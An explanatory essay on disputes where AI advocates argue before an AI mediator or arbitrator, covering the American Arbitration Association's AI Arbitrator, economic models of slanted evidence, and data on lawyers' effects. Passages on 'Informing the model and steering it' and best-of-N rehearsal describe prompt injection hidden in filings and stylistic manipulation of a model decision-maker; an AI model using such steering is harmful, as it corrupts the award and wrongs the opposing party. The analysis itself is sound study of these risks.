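# When both sides of a dispute use AI advocates before an AI mediator

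## How two AI advocates can affect a model mediator's decision

Mediation and arbitration settle disputes outside court. A mediator helps the parties reach a settlement and may propose its terms. An arbitrator reads or hears both sides and issues a decision, called an award, which usually binds them. Large language models can now do part of the work of mediators and arbitrators. They can also write each party's arguments, so a dispute may have an AI advocate on each side and an AI mediator or arbitrator between them.

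A *model mediator* is a language model that reads both sides' submissions and proposes or decides an outcome. The term is loose, since some of these systems arbitrate. An *advocate* is an AI system that writes one party's submissions in order to win. Two advocates might offset each other's efforts, make decisions harder to predict, or tilt decisions towards the party with the stronger model. The same process can show all three effects, depending on what one measures.

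### From the file to the decision

In an invented dispute, a builder claims $18,000 for extra drainage work, and the homeowner says she never approved it. Each gives an AI advocate an account of what happened and the documents they hold, such as the contract, invoices, emails and photographs. The two files overlap, but only the builder's includes a site diary, which the homeowner has never seen, and only hers includes a second contractor's opinion that the old drains were sound.

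The advocate then writes a draft, choosing which facts to put first, which clauses and authorities to cite, and how to deal with the awkward documents. Next it can test the draft by giving it to a stand-in for the mediator, ideally the same model, along with a guess at what the other side will file, and asking for a decision. Then it changes the wording and tries again. The crudest version is *best-of-N selection*, which means writing N versions and submitting the one that scores highest for persuasion. A law firm can do something similar with a mock hearing, but few clients with an $18,000 claim would pay for even one.

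Both submissions then go to the model mediator, often with a reply in which one party answers the other. The mediator produces either a verdict (the builder wins or loses) or a figure (the homeowner pays $11,000). The *merits* are the strength of a party's case on the facts and rules, apart from how anyone argues it. The model has no independent access to the merits, only to the papers that the two AI advocates selected and arranged for their own sides.

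### The AI Arbitrator

The closest real case with published rules is the AI Arbitrator, which the American Arbitration Association opened in November 2025. The association is a US not-for-profit that administers private arbitrations. Its AI Arbitrator takes construction disputes between two parties if both opt in and an arbitrator can decide the dispute on documents alone. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that claims are limited to $25,000 each and that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards. According to the association's *Release Notes* of July 2026, the platform handles only claims for money and offers no binding arbitration in California.

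Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the claimant pays $2,500 and files a short overview of the dispute, the sum it wants and the arbitration agreement. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the process and answer. The claimant then files its proof, the respondent answers it and the claimant replies, with ten business days for each step. Submissions may include a written statement, evidence, exhibits and legal authority, and neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything else. There is no hearing where anyone could question the homeowner, so a party's advocate controls almost everything the model receives from that side. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) dates the rules to 18 February 2026, so it may describe a later version, but it outlines the same process.

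According to *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's public guide to the service, the model next summarises each party's claims, exhibits and authorities, and the parties check and comment on the summaries. They see nothing more until the final award. The system drafts summaries of the key issues, which a human arbitrator reviews and edits. It then drafts an analysis of each issue, which the human can comment on, and finally a proposed award with brief reasons. The human may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. By choosing the service, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which the human validates and finalises.

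The AI Arbitrator is a model mediator whose draft is reviewed by a person, so the effect of advocacy on the award depends partly on how much that person changes. Brodies' *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026) points out that the human can read everything the AI read, and so is in much the same position as a traditional decision maker. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency of a reviewer to accept a coherent draft's framing or even its conclusion. Mondaq raises a similar concern about first drafts. Neither measures the effect. In July 2026 the association fixed a fault that had let arbitrators move on to the sums in the award before giving the required feedback on the key issues, but that feedback can still be cursory. A reviewer will probably catch a misread invoice. It is much harder to notice a close call that the draft has plausibly settled one way, and an advocate has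 most to gain in close calls.

By late October 2026 the service did not appear to have expanded beyond two-party, documents-only construction cases. Brodies described it that way on 28 October, as did the association's own guide that month. In May the National Law Review had described plans to add disputes between insurers and healthcare providers next, and cases with more than two parties later. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), published the same month, expected other dispute types within the year. Use also seems to have started slowly. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the system had not issued an award as of March. The association advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time, but the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave nearly the same figures in October 2025, before the service opened, and attributed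 them to early testing. None of these sources reports how claimants and respondents fared, with or without AI-written filings.

Another provider, the Canadian firm ADR Chambers (2026), launched aiADR for small claims in August 2026. The AI makes the legal and factual findings and reaches a decision, then a human arbitrator confirms that the reasoning is sound.

Mondaq compared the frameworks of three arbitration bodies and found that each regulates the tribunal's use of AI more tightly than counsel's. One of the three, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guideline, generally keeps arbitrators from regulating a party's "private" use of AI, but it is unclear whether drafting a submission counts as private. The American Arbitration Association's rules require parties to behave honestly but contain no provision on who or what writes their statements.

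### Rehearsing before the same system

The association also sells the Resolution Simulator, which lets one party rehearse a dispute. The party uploads the materials for both sides, checks the issues that the AI identifies, and receives an issue-by-issue analysis with citations to the record, followed by a simulated decision. No human arbitrator takes part. Lawyers first expected the tool in June 2026, but the American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* gives an August launch date. The tool will handle documents-only commercial and construction cases, excluding international disputes and those between insurers and healthcare providers. It therefore covers more kinds of dispute than the AI Arbitrator.

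When the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the simulator in March, it said the tool uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator and suggested that parties use it to develop their legal or negotiation strategy. Dechert advises parties to "trial-run their dispute packages" on it. A party could easily use it for the loop of drafting and testing described above, by holding the opponent's papers fixed, varying its own statement, and comparing the decisions. The association does not market the tool for that purpose, and the rehearsal would be imperfect because the user has to guess what the other side will file and the simulation leaves out the human arbitrator's edits. Still, before filing anything, a party that rehearses can study the same kind of analysis of the issues that the model produces in a real case but the parties never see.

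Both parties can buy the rehearsal, of course. Whether that restores the balance depends on how well each of them uses it.

### Informing the model and steering it

An advocate can improve the decision by raising relevant points that the model would otherwise have overlooked. Suppose the builder's advocate finds, deep in the correspondence, an email in which the homeowner wrote "go ahead with the drains", and quotes it beside the contract clause on extra work. A model reading the whole file might have missed that email. The party in the wrong can also raise such points. For example, the homeowner may owe the money and still be right that the builder billed four hours twice.

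Manipulation is wording that influences the model's decision without adding information about the dispute. The most blatant form is prompt injection, in which a party hides instructions to the AI inside a document. Brodies mentions attempts to influence judicial proceedings this way in Brazil and the United States. Milder forms might include a confident tone, length, or a layout that happens to sway the model's decision.

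Much ordinary advice falls between the two. Dechert recommends organising submissions "with AI readability in mind", with clear headings, exhibits in a logical order and concise position statements. That should help a model find the real evidence, but the same headings could also sway it. A commentary on Mondaq raises the possibility that style and formatting could themselves make an argument more persuasive to an AI, and that the process could come to favour well-financed parties with the resources to learn how it works.

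A rough way to sort these devices is to ask whether the other side could use them too. The homeowner's advocate cannot use the "go ahead" email, because it proves the builder's point. It can use the confident tone and the tidy layout, and if these work equally well for true and false claims, they are no evidence of which claim is true. The test does not settle what is fair, since clear writing is also open to both sides and nobody would call it manipulation. But it does isolate the *truth advantage*, the extra persuasive power an advocate has because its side is correct, which is what matters for accuracy.

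### Two senses of "cancel"

The claim that two advocates cancel out can mean two things. *Average cancellation* means that neither side gains from the advocacy over many cases. For example, builders as a group do no better or worse against homeowners than they would have done if nobody had used an advocate. *Case-level cancellation* means that each case ends as it would have ended without advocacy. A party with one dispute cares about case-level cancellation. Average cancellation is much easier to achieve, and it can occur even when many decisions are wrong, as long as the errors fall evenly on both groups.

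Any claim that the advocates' effects cancel out also requires comparing four conditions: no advocate, one advocate, two of equal skill, and two of unequal skill. Someone who compares two equal advocates with one will conclude that the second repairs the damage, but may blame the pair for that damage after comparing them with none.

### An illustration in numbers

A small model makes this concrete. Its numbers are invented, and it is an illustration only. Call the party that ought to win the rightful side, and suppose that it wins whenever a score S is above zero:

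S = m + t + (k1 − k2) + (e1 − e2)

The merits, m, are the margin by which the rightful side's case is better. The truth advantage, t, counts only if the rightful side has an advocate. The rightful side's advocate has skill k1 and the opponent's has skill k2, where skill is the power to persuade this particular mediator. The *skill gap* is k1 − k2. The terms e1 and e2 stand for luck, such as a phrase that happens to persuade the model or an argument that happens to fail. Each is independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. An absent advocate contributes neither skill nor noise. We set m = 1 and start with t = 0.

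| Condition | S before noise | Rightful side wins |
|---|---|---|
| No advocates | 1 | 100% |
| Only the other side has an advocate (k2 = 1.5) | −0.5 | 31% |
| Two equal advocates | 1 | 76% |
| Two advocates, the rightful side's weaker by 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Two advocates, the rightful side's stronger by 1 | 2 | 92% |
| Two advocates, the stronger on either side at random | 0 or 2 | 71% |
| Two equal advocates, with t = 0.5 | 1.5 | 86% |

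When the advocates are equally skilled, their skill terms cancel out. Their noise terms are independent, so the difference between them has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The rightful side loses when this difference falls below −1, which happens in 24% of cases.

"It cancels" is true of this model on average, because S still averages 1, as it did without advocates. If the mediator set settlements in proportion to S, the average settlement over many cases would not change. Builders would still win half their cases against homeowners, as long as each group is in the right equally often. "It is noisier" is also true, because about one in four cases now ends the wrong way and none did before, which benefits the builders and homeowners who deserved to lose.

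When the advocates differ in skill, the mediator's decision favours the side with the better one. The rightful side wins 92% of the time with the better advocate and 50% with the worse one. If the better advocate is assigned at random, neither builders nor homeowners gain as a group, so the effects still cancel on average. But accuracy falls to 71%, from 76% with equal advocates, because the rightful side, already likely to win, gains 16 percentage points from a better advocate and loses 26 from a worse one. The side with the better advocate also wins 71% of cases, though the match is a coincidence: it wins 92% of the cases in which it is right and 50% of those in which it is wrong. In a real market, the better advocate is unlikely to be assigned at random. If it regularly went to insurers, or to whichever party has more cases and more money, the effects would no longer cancel on average.

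These results depend on the inputs, several of which can be measured. For example, simulated legal disputes can be used to measure how often stronger advocates beat weaker ones. The margin on the merits has a large effect. At m = 3, the rightful side wins 98% of the time with equal advocates, so wrong outcomes are concentrated in close cases. The results also depend on how independent the advocates' noise is. Two copies of one model, rehearsed against the same simulator, might make similar errors, and if their noise had a correlation of 0.5, the rightful side's 76% win rate would rise to 84%. For the errors to cancel in each close case, they would have to match almost exactly every time.

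The most generous assumption in the table is the first row, where the mediator always finds the right answer unaided and advocates can only do harm. A real model facing an unsorted file will miss things, including the "go ahead" email. If it decided 80% of cases correctly on its own, two equal advocates with no truth advantage would lower that to 76%, while two with a truth advantage of 0.5 would raise it to 86%. Debate is a method of overseeing AI in which two systems argue opposite answers before a judge that knows less than they do. Its proponents are counting on the truth advantage being real and large enough to improve the judge's decisions.

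## When opposite slants cancel in theory

Economists modelled disputes between slanted parties long before AI advocates existed. In a typical model, two parties know more than the person who decides, they want opposite decisions, and each chooses what to show. This work is useful for working out what has to be true for two slants to cancel. It doesn't involve language models, so it gives no direct evidence of how a real AI mediator behaves.

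### Sceptical reading and competition

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They assumed that a party may withhold facts, but that the decision-maker can verify anything it discloses.

Under that assumption, a sceptical decision-maker can learn a great deal from what a party leaves out. Suppose the builder in the drainage dispute earns more for more hours, and the mediator knows he keeps timesheets. If he proves only that his crew worked at least 20 hours, the mediator should assume they worked exactly 20, because he would have proved a higher number if he could. A builder whose crew worked 26 hours therefore does better to prove 26. The same reasoning applies at every number, so he reveals the true figure even with no opponent.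 This is why Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences.

Competition does not generally make up for a decision-maker's lack of that sophistication or knowledge, but it can when the parties' interests are opposed enough. As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the logic, all the information comes out if some party wants the truth known, whatever it is. A dispute over a sum of money fits this well, since any fact that hurts the builder helps the homeowner. The mediator then only needs to accept the claims it can verify.

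But a party that wants a fact known must also have proof of it. The homeowner has never seen the builder's site diary. If it shows that his crew spent two of the billed days on another job, both safeguards fail, because she cannot produce the diary and a mediator with no evidence that it exists has no reason to count the builder's silence against him.

### A naive jury that still decides correctly

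Reading evidence sceptically is hard for a decision-maker. In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) modelled a jury that doesn't do it. The jury starts with a bias towards one side and treats the evidence as a random sample, although the parties selected it. It still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence. Froeb and Kobayashi concluded that critics may have overstated the harm done by jurors' biases and rules of thumb.

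A simplified example with coin flips shows how opposite slants can cancel. Suppose the right award is 60% of the claim, and a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Each party can flip it any number of times at a fixed price per flip. The claimant shows the jury only heads, the respondent shows only tails, and the jury awards the share of heads among the results it sees. A head takes 1.67 flips on average and a tail takes 2.5, so evidence is cheaper for the claimant, who deserves the larger share. Each party stops when one more favourable result would cost more than it would gain. If the claim is worth the price of 125 flips, they stop at 18 heads and 12 tails, and the jury awards 60%.

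If the jury starts out as though it had already seen five heads, the claimant saves money by showing 13 heads instead of 18. The respondent still shows 12 tails, and the award stays at 60%. This correction fails when the bias is so strong that the claimant doesn't need to show any heads. If the jury starts with 30 imaginary heads, the respondent shows about nine tails and the award rises to 77%.

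The result depends on support for the wrong answer being harder to find than support for the right one. That is plausible for documents but much less so for prose, since a language model can write a confident paragraph for either side about as easily. If heads and tails are equally easy to produce, the two parties in the example show equal numbers of each and the award is 50%, whatever the truth. A naive mediator that counts well-written paragraphs as evidence would have the same problem.

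### The best item on each side

In a later paper, *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000), Kobayashi and Froeb compared two ways of estimating the right answer. An adversarial regime uses each party's most favourable piece of evidence. An inquisitorial regime uses the average of all the evidence that a neutral official gathers. The parties have better information, but the official has no stake in the outcome. Kobayashi and Froeb found that neither regime dominates the other.

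The drainage dispute can illustrate the adversarial version. Suppose each document, taken alone, supports an award between 0 and 1, where 1 means the full $18,000, and every value is equally likely. The right award is the mean, 0.5, or $9,000. The builder's advocate looks through n1 documents and shows the mediator the one supporting the highest award, while the homeowner's looks through a separate set of n2 and shows the one supporting the lowest. The mediator does not know the range in advance and averages the two awards.

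On average, n random points divide the range into n + 1 equal gaps. The highest of the builder's documents therefore falls at n1/(n1 + 1) on average, and the lowest of the homeowner's at 1/(n2 + 1). The expected result is

½ × [n1/(n1 + 1) + 1/(n2 + 1)]

| Builder's documents | Homeowner's documents | Expected result | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0.91 | $16,400 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | $9,000 |
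| 20 | 5 | 0.56 | $10,100 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.51 | $9,100 |

When both sides search the same number of documents, their slants cancel exactly on average, even though each side shows a very unrepresentative document. If the builder searches 20 and the homeowner searches 5, the builder gains about $1,100. A mediator given both counts could remove this slant by subtracting 0.06. It could even do without the homeowner's evidence, by subtracting 0.41 from the best of ten documents searched by the builder.

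The slant almost disappears at 200 against 50 because this evidence has hard limits and both advocates get close to them. With bell-shaped (normal) evidence, which has no such limits, 20 against 5 shifts the average by 0.35 standard deviations, and 200 against 50 still shifts it by 0.25. More searching by both sides is therefore a poor way to correct the slant if the ratio between them stays the same.

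Best-of-N selection has the same structure, with drafts in place of documents. If the builder's advocate writes 20 drafts and the homeowner's writes five, the mediator sees the draft most favorable to the builder out of 20 and the one most favorable to the homeowner out of five. Knowing both numbers would help the mediator correct for the difference, but the American Arbitration Association's rules do not require a party to disclose how many drafts it discarded. The numbers would not be enough on their own, because 20 nearly identical drafts offer less choice than 20 different ones, and a stronger model may write drafts that are more persuasive on average, which would help its side even at equal N.

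### Lopsided evidence

The slants from equal searches cancel in the table partly because the evidence is symmetric around its mean. Suppose instead that most estimates of the drainage cost cluster at the low end and a few are very high. If they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the highest of ten estimates is 2.93 on average and the lowest is 0.10. The midpoint is 1.51, about 50% above the true mean, so the builder gains even though both sides searched equally hard.

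Lopsidedness can matter even when both parties have the same documents. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models two litigants who offer competing interpretations of evidence that everyone can see. An AI advocate does similar work once the exhibits are in. The court chooses whichever interpretation makes the evidence more likely and awards the corresponding damages. If the court can rank the interpretations perfectly, both parties propose the most likely one, because an opponent could beat any exaggeration with a slightly more moderate interpretation.

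If the court makes errors, the parties can gain by exaggerating, because a more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but brings in more money when it does. If likelihood falls at the same rate in both directions as interpretations become more extreme, the two parties exaggerate by the same amount. Otherwise, one party can exaggerate more, and Froeb and colleagues found that the expected award then favours the party with the more extreme and less likely interpretation. This bias shrinks as the court gets better at telling the interpretations apart, or as the evidence grows. On this account, a more discerning mediator reduces the slant both by making fewer mistakes and by giving the advocates less reason to exaggerate.

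### Noise around the average

The next table uses the document example to show how far a single decision can be expected to fall from the right one, which the analysis so far doesn't cover. It compares the typical error from averaging the two extremes with that of a neutral official who averages every document. Errors are in standard deviations of a single document.

| Documents per side | Mean of all documents | Two extremes, uniform evidence | Two extremes, bell-shaped evidence |
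|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

With uniform evidence, the two extremes give a more precise estimate than the full average when each side has eight or more documents, because the extremes fall near the ends of the range and their midpoint is close to its middle. With bell-shaped evidence, the extremes are less precise than the full average once each side has more than one document, and ten times as much searching cuts the error only from 0.41 to 0.30. This difference helps explain why neither regime in Kobayashi and Froeb's comparison dominates.

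Selected evidence can, however, be more informative than random evidence. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest of k draws with one random draw. If the noise is normal and the evaluator allows for the selection, the highest draw is more informative because it varies less: the highest of ten has a standard deviation of 0.59, against 1 for a single draw. If the noise is exponential, the highest draw is less informative because the long upper tail makes it vary more. The paper also shows that as k grows without limit, the error from normal noise vanishes, while some error from exponential noise always remains.

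A mediator that knew N might therefore learn more from a party's best draft than from its first, but only if the drafts' persuasive force varies in the right way around the merits, which isn't obvious. A draft may score highest because an odd phrase happens to work on one model, and rare, large effects like this give a distribution a long tail.

### Claims that a party can falsify

The parties discussed so far could hide or select evidence but not invent it. In *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, Emons and Fluet (2007) allowed both parties to falsify evidence. An arbiter must set a sum of money, and both parties know the right figure. A party that reports a different figure pays half the square of the difference, so large lies cost disproportionately more than small ones.

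A claimant who testifies alone overstates by 1 unit, because exaggerating further would hurt the claimant more than the larger award would help. The arbiter expects this, subtracts 1 and gets the right figure. When both parties testify, the arbiter gives each report half the weight, so each party gains half as much from exaggerating and does so by only 0.5. The arbiter then averages one report that is 0.5 too high with one that is 0.5 too low and gets the right figure every time, which is case-level cancellation.

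The slants cancel only if falsifying takes both parties the same effort and the arbiter knows how much. Suppose the same distortion took one party half the effort it took the other, while the arbiter kept averaging. That party would overstate by 1, the other would still understate by 0.5, and every award would be 0.25 too high. A better AI advocate might have this effect by making an unlikely story easier to support.

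The order of filing can also matter. Emons and Fluet found that if the second party sees the first party's claim before answering, there is an equilibrium in which both tell the truth, because an exaggerated claim would provoke an exaggerated answer. (In an equilibrium, neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy.) With the AI Arbitrator, the claimant files first and the respondent answers, so a truthful equilibrium could exist there. But there is still an equilibrium in which both parties exaggerate by 0.5, and Emons and Fluet saw no clear reason why parties would settle on the truthful one.

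Opposite exaggerations also can't offset each other unless both parties testify. In the model in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011), the parties choose whether to testify, and they never both do. If the evidence strongly favours one party, only that party testifies, and if it is close to what the arbiter already expected, neither does.

Exact cancellation in the 2007 model also requires that the arbiter can name any figure. Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, gave the decision-maker only two options and found that some deception succeeds. In the simplest example, the truth is a number, and one party, say the builder, should win if it is zero or more. Winning is worth 1 to each party, and a lie lowers a party's payoff by the lie's distance from the truth. The decision-maker averages the two reports and rules for the builder if the average is zero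 or more.

If the true number is above 0.5, a lie large enough to win isn't worth it to the homeowner, and both parties tell the truth. At 0.25, such a lie is sometimes worth it, and each party tells the truth half the time. When the builder lies, he reports a number between 0.25 and 0.75, and when the homeowner lies, she reports one between −0.75 and −0.25. She wins wrongly whenever her lie is further from zero than his report, which happens 37.5% of the time. The error rate is higher in closer cases, and at 0.1 the same reasoning gives 48%.

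If the true number is −0.25, the builder wins wrongly just as often. Over many cases the lies cancel and neither side gains, but plenty of individual decisions are wrong. Vaccari's model also has equilibria in which the decision-maker is always right, but those equilibria depend on implausible beliefs about what an unexpected report means.

A mediator that sets a sum may therefore be harder to mislead than one that has to answer yes or no. But limiting a service to money claims would not avoid yes-or-no questions, because the sum often depends on one, such as whether the homeowner approved the work.

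### When one side knows more

Advocates may differ in what they know as well as in how hard they search. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compared an arbitrator who hears two interested parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties was strictly better, even when the lone investigator was on average as well informed as they were. The advantage came from the burden of proof, the rule about who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

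To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the builder and the homeowner are equally likely to be right. The builder can prove his case 90% of the time when he is right, while the homeowner can prove hers only 50% of the time when she is right. If neither proves anything, the arbitrator should find against the builder, who would probably have had proof if he were right. This produces the wrong result in 5% of all cases. An investigator who finds the truth 70% of the time, the average of the two parties' rates, and otherwise guesses would be wrong in 15%.

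In this example, improving the builder's access to proof reduces errors further, while a small improvement in the homeowner's access has no effect. Shin (1997) described a general version of this in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures* as increasing returns to an interested party's information. Unequal access to proof can help an arbitrator who understands the inequality. But an arbitrator who mistakenly puts the burden of proof on the homeowner gets 25% of cases wrong, which is worse than investigating alone.

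Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler (2025), in *Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems*, reached a less favourable result for unequal parties. They assumed that the systems differ mainly in the judge's power to limit bias in what the parties provide, which is greater in an inquisitorial system. The adversarial system produced better settlements when the parties were evenly matched, but the inquisitorial system did better once their costs or resources were more than moderately unequal, because the judge could restrain the party with the advantage.

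The two results are compatible, because Shin's arbitrator can use an imbalance of information against the better-informed party, while Habib and colleagues were concerned with bias that reaches the settlement. Habib and colleagues' result seems the safer guide for unequal AI advocates. A model mediator may be able to infer that a builder should have timesheets, but it is much harder to infer which party had the better model. The AI Arbitrator is also near the adversarial end, as it may consider only what the parties file.

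### Conditions for cancellation

If a mediator simply averages what it receives, four conditions are enough for the slants to cancel on average:

- **Equal search.** The advocates look through equally good material equally hard. Two parties who buy the same model and run it for the same time come close to this.
- **Symmetric evidence.** Extreme items are as common, and as extreme, on one side of the truth as on the other. This is a fact about the dispute, and equal access to AI does nothing to change it.
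- **Checkable claims.** The mediator can verify what each party shows. It can compare a quotation with the exhibit, but no document will tell it whether a confident tone is justified.
- **Equal treatment.** The mediator gives the same weight to the same quality of submission from either side. In the example with ten documents each, a 60:40 weighting in the builder's favour would raise the expected result from 0.50 to 0.58.

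Some of these four conditions can fail without harm. When the mediator is setting a sum, claims don't have to be checkable if they are equally hard for both sides to falsify. Two imbalances may also happen to offset each other. A mediator can correct for an imbalance if it has the size of the imbalance, but with AI advocates that depends on facts missing from the file, such as the number of discarded drafts and the skill gap. For slants to cancel in an individual case, the noise in each submission must also be small compared with the margin between the two sides on the merits.

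## Why both sides escalate, in theory and in arbitration with human lawyers

Searching a file and testing drafts costs money, and how much is worth spending depends on what the other side spends. Economists study such decisions with contest models, in which rivals spend resources to improve their chances of winning a prize of fixed size. In these models, two parties can both spend heavily and still have roughly the same chances as before, while a party that produces arguments more cheaply can gain an advantage.

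### A contest over a fixed sum

The usual formula comes from Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied lobbying and similar contests. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, adapted it to lawsuits by making the plaintiff's success depend on the defendant's true fault as well as on each side's effort. In its simplest form, side 1's chance of winning is

p = θx1 / [θx1 + (1 − θ)x2]

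The two sides' efforts are x1 and x2, and θ is side 1's chance of winning on the merits, which is also its chance whenever the efforts are equal.

Suppose the builder is side 1, his chance of winning on the merits is 0.4, and the sum in dispute is 100. Each party adds effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. Under this formula, each party's bill is then 100 × p × (1 − p), where p is the builder's chance of winning after both sides' efforts. If a unit of effort costs each of them 1, they buy the same amount, their efforts cancel, and p stays at 0.4. Each spends 100 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 24, for a total of 48. This leaves the builder with an expected 16 instead of 40, and the homeowner with 36 instead of 60.

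| Cost of a unit of effort | Builder's effort | Homeowner's effort | Total spending | Builder's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both | 24 | 24 | 48 | 40% |
| ⅓ for the builder, 1 for the homeowner | 67 | 22 | 44 | 67% |
| 1 for the builder, ⅓ for the homeowner | 15 | 45 | 30 | 18% |
| 1/10 for both | 240 | 240 | 48 | 40% |

When only the builder's costs fall to a third, he produces three times as much argument as the homeowner and becomes more likely to win, despite having the weaker case. Each of them pays 22, so comparing their bills would not reveal his advantage. If a coin toss decided which party got the cheaper advocate, the builder's average chance of winning would be 42%, close to his original chance, but it would be 48 percentage points higher if he won the toss than if he lost it.

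In this model, when AI cuts both parties' cost of producing arguments to a tenth, each spends as much as before and produces ten times as much argument. The parties save nothing, and the mediator has ten times as much to read.

Hirshleifer and Osborne judged outcomes partly by whether the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's fault. When both sides have equal costs, the outcome here meets that standard, because p equals θ. If the mediator awards a share of the claim, the builder gets the 40 he deserves. If it has to name a winner, the formula gives only his chance of winning, so it can show that the two sides' advocacy cancels out on average, but not that it does in each case.

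### Results that depend on the formula

Effort may count for less than the simple formula assumes. *Standards of Proof and Civil Litigation* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2019) raises each side's effort to a power, α, that measures how effective legal spending is. When the parties have equal costs, α affects how much they spend but not their chances of winning. An α of 0.5 would cut each side's spending from 24 to 12 and leave the builder's chance at 40%. When costs are unequal, α also affects the chances of winning. With an α of 0.5, the builder whose costs fell to a third would win 54% of the time instead of 67%.

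*Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* (Katz, 1988) presents a more general model. The judge adds up the merits, each side's arguments and a random element, and finds for the side with the higher total. Tullock's formula is the special case in which every doubling of effort strengthens a side's argument by the same amount and the random element follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. Katz found that a rise in one party's unit costs lowers its chance of winning in the general model too, even if the opponent responds by cutting back. The danger from unequal advocates therefore doesn't depend on Tullock's exact formula.

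It is less certain that an equal cut in costs is harmless. In Katz's model, when costs fall for both sides, the party whose returns diminish more slowly benefits. The builder might have a long correspondence that keeps yielding usable points, while the homeowner has said everything worth saying in two pages. If his effort has an exponent of 1 and hers an exponent of 0.9, giving both of them the same cheap model, and with it about ten times the volume, would raise his chance of winning from 40% to about 46%.

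In Katz's model, extra spending provokes the other side to spend more only when it comes from the underdog, though lawyers often claim this of either side. The underdog's spending makes the case closer, and an extra argument is worth most in a close case. In the example where each side spends 24, if the builder, who is the underdog, raised his spending to 30, the homeowner's best reply would be to spend slightly more, 24.7. If she raised hers to 30, his best reply would be to drop to 22.1. Total spending is also highest in close cases. Each side spends 25 when the merits are even, but only 9 when one side has a 90% chance of winning.

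A noisier mediator would weaken the incentive to spend in a close case. Doubling the random element in the logistic version cuts each bill from 24 to about 12, because an extra argument is less likely to decide the outcome. It also raises the builder's chance of winning from 40% to 45%, so the side with the weaker case benefits.

The simple formula is least believable at the extremes. If the builder files one page and the homeowner files nothing, he wins with certainty, whatever the page contains. And enough effort can win almost any case. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, object that even unlimited argument may not guarantee a win, and propose a formula in which the unsound part of each side's argument helps the opponent:

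p = [ax1 + (1 − b)x2] / (x1 + x2)

Here a and b are the shares of each side's argument that are sound. If 60% of the builder's argument is sound and 80% of the homeowner's is, the builder wins 40% of the time at equal costs, as before. Cutting his costs to a third now raises his chance of winning only to 50%, and no amount of effort could raise it above 60%. A mediator that checks each claim against the exhibits might behave more like this, while one that confident prose can sway might be closer to Tullock's version.

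Spending also depends on who pays the costs. All the figures above assume that each party pays its own. Osório and Luppi point out that if the loser also pays the winner's costs, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its effort, spending rises without limit under Tullock's formula. The formula then predicts that no case reaches trial, although many do.

### The decision to hire an advocate

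Contest models let the parties choose how much to spend, while a simpler model lets them choose only whether to hire an advocate. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) used such a model to examine human lawyers. In the model, a lawyer charges x and moves the expected award by an amount a in the client's favour.

Suppose a is 10 and x is 4. If only one party hires a lawyer, that party gains 6 and its opponent loses 10. If both hire, the lawyers' effects cancel and each party loses 4. Hiring therefore leaves a party 6 better off whatever the other does, because it gains 6 instead of nothing if the other doesn't hire, and loses 4 instead of 10 if the other does. So both parties hire, though both would be better off if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

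The dilemma requires only that a lawyer be worth the fee to a party acting alone. But for both parties to end up worse off, the lawyers must also be reasonably well matched. If the builder's lawyer moved the award by 16 and the homeowner's by 10, the builder would come out 2 ahead after paying his lawyer's fee and would have no reason to agree that neither side hire a lawyer.

Parties who deal with each other repeatedly have a better chance of keeping an agreement not to use lawyers. Ashenfelter and colleagues mention union contracts that send certain grievances to expedited arbitration, which usually prohibits lawyers. A homeowner who will never hire the same builder again has no ongoing relationship to protect.

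### Four sets of disputes

The main test uses wage disputes between New Jersey municipalities and their police and firefighters from 1978 to 1995. Under the state's final-offer system, each side proposed a pay rise and the arbitrator had to choose one of the two. Ashenfelter and colleagues collected 814 cases with information on who had a lawyer. They compared the results with earlier researchers' figures on union grievances over dismissals, civil claims that a Pittsburgh court sent to arbitration, and child custody in two California counties.

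| Outcome | Neither side has a lawyer | Only this side | Only the opponent | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey: employer's offer chosen | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% |
| Dismissals: union wins the grievance | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Pittsburgh: share of claim awarded to the plaintiff | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| California: mother gets physical custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

In every set, a party did better when it alone had a lawyer and worse when only its opponent did. When both sides had lawyers, most of this effect disappeared, although mothers did 10 percentage points worse than when neither side had one.

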